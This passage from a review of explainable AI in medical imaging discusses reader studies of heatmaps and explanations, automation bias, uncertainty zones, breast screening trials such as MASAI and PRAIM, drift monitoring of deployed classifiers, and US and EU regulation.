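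The noise still affected the student's predictions. On test films where the noise appeared equally often in both classes, the student's sensitivity differed by 38 percentage points between patients whose films fitted the training pattern and those whose films did not. The difference was 100 points for the ordinary network and 13 for the one trained on clean films.

In most of the experiments, the teacher's clean set was 20% of the training data, but on skin images even 56 pictures, or 5%, reduced the bias substantially. Developers don't have to label the shortcut in the larger set, but they do have to know enough about likely shortcuts to keep them out of the small one. The student's results became noticeably worse when the noise, or a square in a fixed position, appeared in just 5% of the teacher's diseased films. Boland and colleagues therefore advise developers to remove the most obvious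 cues first, such as treatment devices and hospital logos. A radiologist could leave out films with chest drains, but could not tell by eye which films reveal a patient's race or hospital.

To use Barnett and colleagues' penalty for matches outside the marked area, a radiologist has to know where the disease is visible but does not need to list the possible shortcuts. The penalty can discourage a network from using a marker in the corner of the image, but not from using a scanner's characteristic contrast, which is also present inside the marked area.

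## Showing explanations to the clinician who makes the diagnosis

A radiologist with a queue of patients sees one heatmap for one scan and has to decide quickly whether to accept the classifier's answer. She doesn't have time to edit hundreds of films to check a suspicion, as an auditor can. The explanation helps her if it makes her more likely to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Researchers test this in reader studies, in which clinicians diagnose a fixed set of cases with and without an aid.

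The measured benefit of an explanation depends heavily on what it is compared with. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, first unaided, then with a classifier's prediction, and finally with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5%. Without the middle step, the heatmap would have seemed to add six percentage points. The prediction alone accounted for 5.2 of them, and the other 0.8 was not statistically significant.

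The reviewers rated only eight of the studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 118 people without medical expertise each saw one of three kinds of explanation. Those who saw counterfactual images reported the best understanding and the most trust and satisfaction, but none of these measures shows whether someone would catch a wrong diagnosis.

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, of which 53 dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. Thirty-eight reported that these made the AI's output easier to interpret and improved accuracy. Twenty-two found that the format mattered, because some formats added mental effort or led people to rely on the AI too much. At least seven studies reported both findings.

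### Marking a place the reader can check

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, report one of the clearer gains from showing explanations. They asked 113 radiologists to judge whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. Seven of the X-rays did. Every radiologist saw a classifier's score for each X-ray, and half of the radiologists, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap.

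Radiologists' balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 83.8% with heatmaps and 79.1% with only the classifier's score, a difference of 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). The classifier alone scored 82.2%. It found five of the seven lesions, which implies three false alarms on the other 43 films and 45 correct answers out of 50. Radiologists who saw only the score would therefore have done better on average by accepting every answer. Those with heatmaps did slightly better than the classifier.

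A coloured patch plausibly helps because lung lesions are often small and easy to overlook, and the radiologist can judge for herself whether the patch contains one. The same design also worked in a Siemens factory, where heatmaps raised workers' balanced accuracy at spotting faulty circuit boards by 7.7 points. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from directing people's attention to the right place. However, the medical experiment included only seven lesions, so each one accounted for about seven points of a radiologist's balanced accuracy, and another seven films might have given a different result.

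*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger set of readings, in which 125 participants looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Each participant read every scan once without AI, once with an AI prediction, and once with a prediction plus annotations on the scan, in separate sessions. The annotations made participants less likely to dismiss correct predictions and improved their performance and confidence, particularly on difficult cases with bleeding.

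The experiment has since appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that correct predictions with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84. For a reader who is right 80% of the time, the odds would rise from 4 to 1 to about 7.4 to 1, an accuracy of 88%. But this figure compares annotated predictions with no AI, so some of the gain came from the predictions themselves. It also covers only cases where the prediction was right. The annotations did not save a significant amount of time, since readers still had to check them.

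In both experiments the explanation showed doctors where to look. This can help even if the explanation poorly describes how the classifier works, because doctors then inspect the tissue themselves. The gains are therefore good evidence that marking scans helps, but weaker evidence that doctors benefit from understanding a classifier's reasons.

A mark adds less when the whole lesion is already in view, as in a close-up of a mole. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier that also names the warning signs it detects and marks where they are. Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles, first with the classifier's prediction and later with the explanation added. Their mean balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22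 stayed the same.

On 16 images, a gain of 2.8 percentage points is less than half an image per dermatologist. Everyone also saw the explained version second, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the same images again. Gaube and colleagues avoided this problem by randomising the order.

Chanda and colleagues also tracked the dermatologists' eye movements. The dermatologists' gaze stopped at more points when they disagreed with the classifier, which the researchers interpret as a sign of greater mental effort. If disagreeing takes more effort, a tired doctor may be more likely to accept the classifier's answer, but this experiment did not test that.

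### When the classifier is wrong

An explanation would be most valuable when the classifier is wrong. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment on this that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and gave them descriptions and chest X-rays of real patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

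Each clinician saw two cases without AI and six with a classifier's predictions. In three of the six, the predictions came from a reasonably accurate classifier, and in the other three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example by training it to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap with each prediction. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

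| Classifier | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased classifier made clinicians less accurate, and heatmaps reduced that loss by 2.3 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have had no effect. Even if they had recovered 7.2 points, clinicians would still have been less accurate than with no classifier.

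Some of the heatmaps did contain a clue: they highlighted signs of low bone density, which is common in old age but irrelevant to pneumonia. Jabbour points out that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey. That may be especially hard on a chest X-ray, where the ribs lie over the lungs, so a patch that marks bone can look like a sensible place to find pneumonia. These clinicians also worked on hospital wards rather than in radiology, and radiologists might have noticed more.

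Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested a classifier that turned out to be inaccurate. It had done well on its own test images, but was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations of fingers, hands and arms from an Australian hospital. Twelve of the 21 showed nothing wrong, so labelling every examination "normal" would have produced the same score.

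The participants were 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays. Each read three of the examinations, gave an answer, and could then change it after seeing a heatmap and again after seeing the classifier's diagnosis with its confidence as a percentage. This feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the classifier was wrong or when students read examinations that showed an injury or disease. Participants reported trusting the classifier less at the end than at the beginning, so some had probably noticed that it was unreliable. Since nobody saw the diagnosis without a heatmap, we cannot tell from this experiment whether the heatmap made the wrong answers more or less convincing.

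Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, partly explains these results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments, including one on mammograms, in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another trial, wrong advice misled even doctors trained in AI. Sánchez cautions that the evidence comes from single or limited studies, which cannot establish how large or lasting the effect is. As a rough indication of its size, clinicians in Jabbour's experiment were about 14 points less accurate with the biased classifier than with the standard one when neither came with heatmaps.

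### How the error rate changes the result

Clinicians also make the opposite mistake of dismissing correct answers. Gaube and colleagues found that this did more harm than accepting wrong ones, partly because the classifier was right on 40 of the 50 scans, which gave participants four times as many chances to reject a correct answer as to accept a wrong one. Dismissing 10% of the correct answers would lead to four mistakes, while accepting 30% of the wrong answers would lead to three.

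*Calibrating Reliance*, a 2026 paper, reports a similar pattern among more than 300 medical professionals, who diagnosed cases from six kinds of examination, including knee MRI scans and spinal X-rays. They gave their own opinion before seeing the AI's. Accuracy rose by only 2 points on average, and ignoring good advice was more common and more harmful than following bad advice.

An explanation that merely makes clinicians agree with the classifier more often can therefore help or harm. Let e be the classifier's error rate, A the share of its right answers that a reader accepts, and B the share of its wrong answers that she accepts. For a yes-or-no diagnosis,

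reader's accuracy = (1 − e)A + e(1 − B)

Suppose a reader who sees only the classifier's answers accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. With a persuasive explanation, the reader accepts 95% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones. With an informative explanation, the reader also accepts 95% of the right answers, but only 30% of the wrong ones. The table gives the reader's accuracy.

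| Classifier's error rate | Answer only | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 90% | 92.5% |
| 25% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 88.8% |
| 40% | 78% | 75% | 85% |

The persuasive explanation improves accuracy when the classifier is good, has no effect when a quarter of its answers are wrong, and reduces accuracy when 40% are wrong. In general, if the classifier's error rate is e, an explanation that raises A by g and B by h is useful only if (1 − e)g is greater than eh. The numbers in this example are invented, but the range of error rates is realistic. The classifier was wrong on 10% of the films in the experiment by Senoner and colleagues, 20% of the scans in the one by Gaube and colleagues, and 43% of the examinations in the one by Rainey and colleagues.

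When a classifier is usually right, both kinds of explanation look like a success, as in the first row, so a higher average accuracy cannot show which kind the readers had. Researchers have to report separately how often readers accepted the classifier's right answers and how often they accepted its wrong ones. A test set with few wrong answers will give a poor estimate of how often readers accept them.

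The relevant error rate is also the one for the doctor's own patients. If a pneumothorax classifier relies on chest drains, a persuasive heatmap could improve average results on a ward but still lead emergency doctors to send home people with a collapsed lung.

### Expertise and the order of events

Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared several types of explanation in two experiments. In one, 623 members of the public judged whether moles were cancerous. In the other, 153 primary care doctors listed possible diagnoses for various skin conditions. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), participants saw the classifier's prediction and its confidence, either alone or with similar images, a heatmap, or a plain-language explanation written by a large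 language model.

All the explanations made members of the public more accurate, mostly because people deferred to the classifier, which was usually right. These were persuasive explanations, in the sense used in the table above. When the classifier was wrong, they made people's answers worse. The language model's explanations were especially persuasive and increased people's confidence even in wrong predictions. People often found vague, generic reasons more convincing than specific ones.

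The doctors were better at resisting wrong predictions, and did best when they saw no explanation. Xu says in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". Explanations did not help these doctors, so the results fit the claim about beginners better than the claim about experts. But these were primary care doctors, not skin specialists, and Chanda and colleagues' dermatologists did gain a little.

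Clinicians with less training have more to gain from a right answer but are less able to recognise a wrong one. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an earlier experiment with chest X-rays. The researchers thought that doctors in internal and emergency medicine might benefit most from AI advice, but warned that explanations for these doctors would have to avoid encouraging blind reliance. A hospital buying software for its night staff in the emergency department should therefore be wary of results obtained with radiologists.

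Clinicians with the same job also respond differently to AI. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* reports that AI assistance improved some radiologists' performance and worsened others'. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, reports similar variation in response to explanations. They asked ten sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans, to estimate the age of a fetus from images. Their model explained its estimates by comparing the scan with stored examples, much as Barnett and colleagues' mammogram model does.

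Nicolson and colleagues found that seeing the model's estimates reduced the sonographers' average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. When a third stage added explanations, some sonographers did worse than with the estimates alone. The sonographers who called the explanations helpful became more confident in some of their answers and less confident in others, while the others' confidence changed little. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that those who found the explanations helpful used them to adjust their confidence from case to case. That would be a good use of an explanation, but with only ten people, the difference between the groups is weak evidence for it.

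In the skin experiments, people relied more on the classifier if they saw its explanation before forming their own view. HospiMedica reports that the findings favour software that makes users commit to a first opinion before showing them the classifier's. This should reduce automation bias, but it may also make people too attached to their first opinion. The professionals in *Calibrating Reliance* gave their own opinion first, and their main mistake was ignoring good advice. A hospital should probably choose the order based on whether its staff more often rely too much on the classifier or ignore its good advice, and on which mistake does more harm.

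### Showing how uncertain the classifier is

Software can show how likely its answer is to be wrong instead of explaining it. A doctor then doesn't have to work out whether a highlighted rib is a good reason to diagnose pneumonia. The simplest display is a percentage. The primary care doctors did best when a percentage was the only extra information they saw. The radiographers in Rainey and colleagues' study also saw a percentage, but it did not protect them from wrong answers.

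At the Radiological Society of North America's 2026 annual conference, researchers including Manisha Bahl, a breast radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, presented a more explicit version for mammograms. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes how this version sorts the classifier's predictions into three zones. Positive predictions are reliable in the "rule-in" zone, and negative predictions are reliable in the "rule-out" zone. In the uncertain zone, the software advises radiologists to rely on their own judgement.

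| Reading | Sensitivity | Cleared mammograms that were free of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| With standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| With the three zones | 95% | 94.6% |

Sensitivity was over 20 points higher than with standard AI, a much larger gain than any from the explanations described above, although the summary of Hall's article gives 93% instead of 95%. The last column is a poor guide to screening. A third of the mammograms that unaided readers cleared showed cancer, which is possible only if the test set contained many cancers. If 1% of women had cancer, a reader with the same sensitivity and a specificity of, say, 80% would be correct for 99.5% of the women she cleared.

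Specificity and AUC did not differ significantly between reading with AI and reading without it. This is somewhat reassuring, since higher sensitivity often brings more false alarms. But a small study could easily miss such an increase, and Bahl says the method needs larger reader studies and tests on more varied groups of women.

Even if the zones are accurate, the benefit depends on how well radiologists do without the classifier's help. Suppose a classifier makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 scans, and the uncertain zone contains 200 scans and 60 of the mistakes. Outside the zone, the classifier is wrong on 40 of 800 scans, or 5%, so relying on it there is safer than relying on it for every scan. Inside the zone, it is right 70% of the time. Telling radiologists to ignore it there would help only if they diagnose these scans better without its answer, and scans that are hard for a classifier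 may also be hard for people. HospiMedica's account of the skin experiments is encouraging because people did better than the classifier when an image had unusual features or irrelevant objects in it, although the classifier did better when the disease was subtle.

Displays of uncertainty can also mislead when a classifier relies on a shortcut. A classifier's percentages are well calibrated if, for example, nine in ten of the scans it scores at 90% show the disease. Developers can check this only for scans like those in the test, and the calibration of D'Amour and colleagues' eye networks diverged on images from a new type of camera. A classifier that has learned to look for chest drains may be confident that a diseased lung without a drain is normal, and the software could then make the dangerous mistake of putting the scan in the rule-out zone. A heatmap would give an alert radiologist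 a chance to notice that something was wrong, though Jabbour's experiment suggests that few would.

The three zones also resemble a proposal from economists. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a paper by Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues, who compared how radiologists use AI predictions with how an ideal reasoner would. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own information. They also treated the two as independent, although both came partly from the same scan. This is the double counting described earlier for hip fractures.

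Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to both. If a hospital followed this advice, no doctor would look at the cases it gave to the AI alone, so an explanation could not help a doctor prevent a mistake. Patients' safety would depend on how well the hospital had tested the classifier and whether it had sent it the right cases.

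## Trying it on patients, approving it and monitoring it

In a reader study, no patient's care depends on the answers. To learn whether a classifier helps patients, researchers have to use it in a clinic and follow people long enough to find out who was ill. Alex John London wanted such trials before routine use, and breast screening now has several.

### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022 (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026). Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is normal practice in Europe. With AI, the software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two (ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening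 results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, 2026). It also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Some grow quickly after the mammogram, but an estimated 20% to 30% are already visible on it.

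| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it. Both rates depend on fewer than 100 cancers, so chance could easily have moved them. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the logarithm of the ratio is

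ln(0.879) ± 1.96 × √(1/82 + 1/93) = −0.129 ± 0.297

which converts to a ratio between 0.65 and 1.18, the interval that Gommers and colleagues report. The data therefore fit anything from a 35% fall in interval cancers to an 18% rise.

The trial's protocol set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so AI would pass if the whole confidence interval lay below 1.20, which it narrowly did. To show that AI reduces interval cancers, the whole confidence interval would have had to lie below 1.00, and it did not. ecancer nevertheless reports that AI-supported screening reduced later diagnoses by 12%, which treats the best estimate as an established effect. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, correctly calls the difference non-significant.

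A trial would have to be far larger to settle the matter. For an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, each group would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1/0.00155 + 1/0.00176) / (ln 0.88)² ≈ 580,000 women

or roughly eleven times as many as MASAI had. The trial also recorded fewer interval cancers of an aggressive type with AI, 43 against 59, but chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in nine.

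The higher sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it should be interpreted carefully because most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening, and only a little from having fewer interval cancers afterwards. Screening found 338 of 420 known cancers (80%) with AI and 262 of 355 (74%) without. Two randomly chosen groups of this size should contain about the same number of women with cancer, yet doctors knew of 65 more in the AI group. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, its sensitivity would still have been 338 of 431, or 78%.

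Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them sooner may help. Others may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more often harmless. That gives some reason for optimism. Later screening rounds will provide better evidence, because they should find fewer cancers if earlier detection is working.

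The result is useful even without a fall in interval cancers, because an earlier analysis of the trial found that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. A screening programme short of radiologists could accept screening that is not much worse, and possibly better, to get that reduction.

MASAI tested radiologists and software together, with at least one radiologist reading every mammogram, so it cannot show how safe the software would be alone. All the women were in Sweden, the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Nobody recorded race or ethnicity. The trial also did not compare AI with and without an explanation. The highlighted areas may have contributed to the result, or the choice of whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram may have produced most of it. The trial does show that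 a hospital can have good evidence for a specific use of a classifier without first establishing which features it responds to.

### A larger study without randomisation

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied 461,818 women at 12 German sites in a project called PRAIM. Vara made the software, and its product can now clear mammograms without a radiologist in Europe, but in PRAIM two radiologists read every examination. The software tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal. When a radiologist cleared a highly suspicious one, an alert marked the worrying region and prompted the radiologist to look again.

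Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, and these changes led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Each alert came after the radiologist's first reading, so it could not influence that reading.

Using a statistical model, the study estimated that 6.7 cancers were detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Estimated recalls for further tests were about equal, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. The raw detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, a difference of only 8%.

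The model was necessary because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use Vara's viewer, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and switched to their usual software for the rest, which left too many women with cancer in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis plan and gave most weight to examinations that had a similar chance of being in either group, given the tag and the radiologists involved. They checked the method in several ways, including a placebo analysis that correctly found almost no effect. The correction, which a randomised trial would not need, is reasonable, but more than half of the reported gain depends on it, and Vara employees helped to write the paper.

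In-situ cancers made up about 0.6 of the one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant. PRAIM supports MASAI's finding of higher detection, and extends it to other sites and to machines from five manufacturers. It could not test MASAI's main result because it had not yet followed the women for long enough to count interval cancers.

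### Trials that act on a risk score

In both studies the classifier helped radiologists read a mammogram. ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish trial published on November 30, 2026, instead used a classifier to choose women for another test after their mammograms had come back clear. According to a Swedish news report, *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026), the software scored the mammograms of 59,810 women and rated 4,555 of them (7.6%) as at high risk of a hidden cancer. Of these, 1,315 joined the randomised part of the trial, in which some were offered an MRI scan and the others continued with ordinary screening.

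Over 27 months, the researchers counted late detections, meaning interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than 15 millimetres and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports 4.8 late detections per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 without. At those rates, offering MRI to 47 high-risk women would prevent one late detection. The rates imply only about 20 late detections in the trial, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

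This partly answers the earlier objection to Mirai and similar models, that nobody had shown that better risk prediction helps patients. Among women the software rated low-risk, the rate of late detection was just under 3 per 1,000, so the score clearly separated the groups. However, every woman in the randomised part had a high score, and the trial varied only the MRI. It did not compare the software with another way of choosing the same number of women. Gudmundsson reports that the researchers do not yet know whether earlier detection will reduce deaths, and that the software is a research tool not approved for clinical use.

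Acting on an unexplained score was also fairly safe here. If the classifier was wrong about a woman, she had an unnecessary MRI, and the MRI showed whether there was anything to treat.

CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the next large trial, EDITH, started in November and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. According to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, about 30 screening centres will take part, and the researchers will randomise whole clinic days instead of individual women. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) describes three groups. In the first, two experts read each mammogram as usual. In the second, the software checks for cancers after an expert has looked. In the third, the software first rates the likelihood of cancer,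 and one expert reads the mammograms with a low rating. EDITH will test AI in a second country, but like MASAI, it will not test software that clears women without an expert reading their mammograms.

### Software that reads scans alone

Most of the evidence for autonomous reading comes from recalculating what would have happened if no person had read some of the scans. Eisemann and colleagues worked out PRAIM's results as if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, which were 56.7% of the total. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, and recalls 15% lower.

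Radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 examinations that the software had tagged as normal. The software working alone would have missed these cancers, which were 1.6% of all those found. That is a small share, but the count excludes any cancers that the radiologists also missed. Those would appear only months or years later, as interval cancers.

The tag may also have made radiologists less careful. In the AI group, they found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 normal-tagged examinations, compared with 0.23 in the comparison group. They spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged examination and 30 seconds on one that was neither tagged nor flagged as suspicious. How radiologists sorted the examinations between viewers could explain the difference in cancers. But if automation bias contributed, a careful human reading would have found more than 45 cancers, and the simulation makes autonomous reading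 look safer than it is.

A Norwegian study of 30,724 3D mammograms had similar limits. It estimated that AI triage could reduce human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening, as reported by Yao and Chae (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*. Using one reader instead of two would reduce reading by only 50%, so a 70% reduction means that no person would look at many of the mammograms.

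Results are worse in some other tests. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* evaluated a system as the only decision-maker on images from three types of machine. With one threshold for all three, the system flagged far too many women. Setting a separate threshold for each machine reduced the flags by nearly a third, but the system still sent at least twice as many cases to radiologists' consensus meetings as the existing programme did. It also performed worse overall than two human readers.

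*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* combined studies of software that clears normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. On average, the software could clear 42.3% of films, with a sensitivity of 97.8% for abnormal ones (95% confidence interval 94.8% to 99.1%). The review compares this with sensitivities of 53.6% to 95.5% for radiologists, depending on their experience and the disease. In a hospital where 300 of every 1,000 films are abnormal, the software would miss about seven of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on which abnormalities it misses. Missing an old scar matters much less than missing a collapsed lung, but an average sensitivity gives both the same weight.

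*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work from 2015 to 2025, concludes that the evidence needed to replace radiologists "has not been produced". MASAI's interval cancer results came out after the review was written, but they do not change this conclusion, because MASAI always kept a radiologist involved. The review's pooled AUC for software working alone was about 0.89, but the AUC in a new screening programme could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. Neither the year of a study nor its design explained this spread, so a hospital cannot use the average to predict its own results.

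### How a tested system goes wrong

A classifier can become less reliable without any change to its program when hospitals replace scanners, new groups of patients arrive, or radiologists change how readily they recall people. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* examined image records from 498 machines, which were most of the machines in the UK's breast screening programme. The machines differed in dose, in parts such as grids and paddles, and in image-processing software, and the software versions also changed over time. The audit did not measure the effect on AI, but it shows that a classifier may receive different images after a routine upgrade, even if the machine is not replaced.

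*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) documents the effects such changes can have. The researchers first tested a Google system on 115,973 British mammograms, mostly from 2016. It found 54.1% of the cancers diagnosed over the next 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Its specificity was slightly lower than the reader's, at 94.3% against 95.2%. It would have recalled 6.5% of the women.

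The researchers used the older mammograms to set a threshold for each of two London screening services. They then ran the system at 12 sites during the winter of 2023 to 2024, without letting its results affect anyone's care. After about two weeks it was flagging more than twice as many women as the human readers, so the researchers raised the thresholds.

| Share of women flagged | AI, old threshold | First reader, same period | AI, new threshold | First reader, same period |
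|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

The researchers wanted the AI to flag at most two percentage points more women than the first reader. The new threshold achieved this at the first service but not at the second.

The system still ranked mammograms as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 for cancers found at screening on both the old and the new images. If a new machine adds 0.1 to every score, the order of the scores stays the same, but a healthy woman's score could rise from 0.45 to 0.55 and exceed a threshold of 0.5. An AUC cannot reveal this kind of failure, which could have sent hundreds of healthy women for further checks.

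A change of machine was one likely cause. In the older data, the system had flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. The human readers had also become stricter about whom to recall, and the mix of patients differed. Kelly and colleagues found the difference between the machines by comparing the results for each, without needing to know which image features had raised the scores.

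### Watching for failure

The quickest check is to track how many scans a classifier flags, since this requires no diagnoses. The first London service analysed 1,358 mammograms before the threshold changed. If the true rate were 6.5%, as in the older data, its standard error would be

√(0.065 × 0.935 / 1,358) ≈ 0.7 percentage points

so chance would usually keep the observed rate between about 5.2% and 7.8%. A rate of 11.3% is an obvious alarm. Sensitivity is much harder to follow. At the rate in that service, 1,358 women would include about ten cancers found at screening. If the system caught nine in one period and seven in the next, its sensitivity would have fallen from 90% to 70%, but this could easily be luck.

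Flag rates are also better at revealing too many alarms than too few. If a new machine had lowered the scores, fewer women would have been flagged, and staff might have welcomed the drop. The missed cancers would have appeared over the following three years. Hospitals should therefore investigate a fall in the flag rate as seriously as a rise, and track the average score for each machine separately so that the overall average doesn't hide a change in one.

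Having radiologists reread a random sample of cleared scans can catch common mistakes, but it is inefficient for rare ones. In PRAIM, radiologists found 0.17 cancers per 1,000 examinations tagged as normal. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 would contain no such cancers about 84% of the time. It is more productive to start with women who later develop cancer and check how the classifier scored their earlier mammograms. This takes years and requires records that link screening to later diagnoses.

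Performance is even harder to measure in small groups of patients. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 cancers found at screening in each group. Two months of data from both services were not enough to judge whether the system worked equally well for everyone. One of EDITH's aims is to develop a monitoring method that could be used nationally.

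Software updates need a different check. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* notes that manufacturers regularly update mammography systems that regulators have already cleared. During PRAIM, Vara updated its product ten times and the underlying AI models three times, so the study's results are an average over several versions. An update may well improve a system, but D'Amour and colleagues found that versions of their eye network with the same test score can behave differently on a new camera.

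Before switching to a new version, a hospital can run it and the old one on the same archive of labelled scans and examine the cases where they disagree. The archive should include recent scans from every machine in use. Old scans alone would show how the software had changed, but not how it would perform on images from a new scanner. Kelly and colleagues expect that a new threshold can correct moderate drift, while a large change in how staff take the images may require retraining. The hospital would then need to test the retrained classifier.

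### What regulators require

In the United States, software that analyses medical images counts as a medical device. For programs that help radiologists detect and diagnose lesions, federal regulations require the manufacturer to describe the algorithm, including its inputs, outputs, main components and limitations, and to test the program and show that it improves readers' performance. The labelling must name the intended patients and compatible machines, summarise the test results and warn of situations in which the program may fail. A manufacturer can meet these requirements by describing the network's design and performance. Neither these regulations nor the FDA's 2025 order on breast cancer risk software requires manufacturers to explain which features in a scan produce a high score.

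Since 2016, US law has exempted some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device, provided the clinicians can independently review the basis for its advice. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so an image classifier does not qualify even if clinicians can review the reasons for its decisions.

Since the end of 2022, US law has also allowed manufacturers to get a plan for future changes approved in advance. The plan sets out what they may change and how they will test it, and they can then make those changes without a new application. This suits classifiers that need new thresholds or regular retraining, but how well it protects patients depends on the tests in the plan.

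The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to evaluate clinical evidence for a device's intended purpose and to keep collecting data on its safety and performance after it goes on sale. Diagnostic software generally also needs a certificate from an independent body. These rules cover whether the device works and whether its benefits outweigh its risks, but they do not require an explanation of each result.

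The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need such a certificate. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the hospital to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, its limitations and the circumstances that could make it unreliable. They must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output only "where applicable", so a manufacturer does not have to build an explanation tool. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and overrule its output.

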